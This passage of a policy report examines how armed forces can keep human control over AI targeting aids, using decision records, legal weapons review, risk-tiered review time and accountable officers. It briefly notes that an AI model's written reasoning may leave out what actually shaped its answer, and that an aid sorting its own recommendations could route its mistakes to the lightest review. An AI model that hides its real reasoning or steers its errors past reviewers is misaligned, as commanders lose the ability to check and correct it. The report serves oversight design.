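Records of recommendations make it safer to delegate decisions, though they don't spread decisions by themselves. A commander who can later check what her battery commander approved has less reason to approve every strike herself. A useful record would show the recommendation, the data behind it, what the officer approved and rejected, and how long each decision took.

War on the Rocks illustrates the use of such evidence with an American drone strike that mistakenly killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The review that followed reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, which gave the military a chance to correct its procedures. Investigators can't reconstruct a decision this way if nobody can follow how an AI system chose the target.

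Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want the Pentagon to keep logs, including the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That reasoning can be misleading, because a model may leave out what influenced its answer. They would therefore also consider having the Pentagon buy only systems whose written reasoning is faithful, though nobody can yet guarantee this.

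Records also fail when nobody reads them. A brigade that receives 120 recommendations an hour creates 2,880 records a day. Reading 5% of them, at five minutes each, would take an officer 12 hours.

Independent review happens before a commander can use the aid. Article 36 requires Australia to review new weapons, and its Department of Defence tells staff to seek legal advice as early as possible when a weapon includes AI. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want it to review decision aids too, by treating them as a "means or method of warfare".

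They propose adding this requirement to Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. By November, Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of an update.

The main weakness of a review is that software changes afterwards. If a review takes three months and the supplier updates the model every month, the force must use either an old version or an unreviewed one. Blycha and colleagues would tie each legal review to a registered version, so that the system could lose its authority after an unauthorised change. A force could then give small changes a quick check and save the full review for large ones. The review must also cover the data, because even a sound model could go wrong with outdated photographs like those suspected in the Minab strike.

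### 120 recommendations an hour

Suppose a brigade's decision aid produces 120 recommendations an hour and each needs 90 seconds of review. One officer can review 40 an hour, which leaves 80 unreviewed. Three officers can review them all only if they never pause. If each rests for ten minutes an hour, the brigade needs four officers at a time, or 12 to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts.

Having only ninety seconds for each decision is a realistic concern. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited rate for the American war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. Several teams working at once would each have longer, but only if the force had enough teams.

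The brigade could keep one reviewer and shorten the reviews. At 20 seconds each, the disputed figure from Gaza, one officer could complete 180 an hour. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports that the human check there amounted to confirming that the target was male. To keep up with the machine, the brigade's reviewer would have to skip most of the review.

A better answer is to spend the time where civilians are most at risk. Three officers have 180 minutes between them in an hour, and the brigade commander could divide that time as follows.

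| Class | Number an hour | Who decides | Review | Total minutes | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No force, and easy to reverse, such as moving fuel | 72 | Duty officer, who can stop any of them | One in six, for 90 seconds | 18 | Duty officer |
| Strike in open country with no sign of civilians | 36 | Battalion commander | All, for 90 seconds | 54 | Battalion commander |
| Strike on a building, or where civilians may be present | 12 | Brigade commander | All, for nine minutes | 108 | Brigade commander |

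The brigade commander remains accountable for all three classes, including the limits she set. In the last class, an analyst might spend four minutes on each strike, a legal adviser three and the commander two. The commander's part would take 24 minutes of her hour. She could name a deputy to make half of these decisions, and the deputy would answer for them as well.

Following British targeting doctrine would take more time. According to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen, since a lawful strike might still ruin ceasefire talks. The article suggests that software could generate objections to each recommendation, which might catch problems that a tired officer misses. The objections would be less useful if they were based on the same faulty data as the original recommendation.

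Most of the protection depends on putting recommendations in the right class. If the aid does the sorting, it can send its own mistakes to the shortest review. The farmhouse goes into the last class because it is a building, however confident the aid is that nobody lives there. The drone could have looked at the farmhouse within ten minutes, so nine would have been almost enough, and the brigade commander would have had a clear reason to wait. Recommendations to move combat troops should not go into the first class, because taking away a screening unit before an attack can be as deadly as a bad strike.

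Finally, the brigade needs a rule for busy hours. If 24 strikes fall into the last class and 24 into the middle one, the total rises from 180 minutes to 270. The brigade can add officers or make fewer strikes, but it shouldn't shorten the reviews. Blycha and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI agents, under which the system would narrow what an agent may do or require a second approver when the agent sends people too many decisions.

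### Recommendations for commanders and for the Pentagon

Rosen and Anderson-Samways agree with CSET that training matters and that forces should keep evidence of what goes wrong. They differ mainly in whom they address. CSET tells commanders how to use the aids they have, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in their IAPS memo, tell the Pentagon what to require, fund and buy.

Besides limits on when to use an aid, CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination and units to renew their certification regularly. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, modelled on the officers who run safety programmes. This officer would document mistakes by software and people, report them to a higher authority and pass on warnings. Combining these reports could reveal a fault that appears only once in each of ten units. But holding the post would not make the officer answerable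 for any particular strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would fill that gap by making one person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. A force could adopt both ideas, as long as the AI officer's career does not depend on the commander whose mistakes that officer reports.

The memo also asks operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. If all 120 recommendations were targets and each went through three stages, the brigade would need nine reviewers instead of three. The memo doesn't say what a unit with only three should do. Its other proposals, including tests in realistic simulations and defences against tampering, might reduce the number of mistakes that reach the reviewers.

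### What forces have tried, and NATO's principles

| Arrangement | Experience with people or ordinary weapons | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Routine, in rules of engagement | Automated air defence works within preset limits; detailed limits for AI agents are a proposal |
| Command by negation | Decades of use at sea | Similar supervision in automated air defence, with fatal mistakes |
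| Accountable Officer | Similar to existing posts for equipment | Australian policy since March 2026, with no published results |
| Meaningful human command | Mission command is long established | One fictional evacuation |
| Records | Used in investigations such as Kabul | Software can keep them, but there is no published trial of whether they improve accountability |
| Independent review | Established for weapons in some countries | Required for new AI weapons in Australia; proposed for American decision aids |

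NATO's members agreed on six principles of responsible use in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy. AI should be lawful, explainable and traceable, reliable, and governable, which includes people being able to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. People should be clearly responsible and accountable for it, and developers and users should try to reduce bias. These principles cover much of what the six arrangements are meant to achieve, but they don't specify who should approve what.

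There is some evidence that NATO has tried to put the principles into practice. In 2022 it set up a review board for data and AI, which began work on a certification standard, and in 2024 it renewed the commitment in a revised strategy. But NATO does not appear to have published a case in which it rejected or changed a system because of the principles, or an assessment of the Maven version it bought in 2025.

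Much of the work falls to member states, which command most of the alliance's forces. The United Kingdom issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024 and has since appointed responsible AI officers across its defence ministry. This arrangement resembles CSET's proposal, but at a higher level. The officers are there to apply the principles, but we can't tell from their appointment whether they can stop a commander from using an aid that fails the standard.
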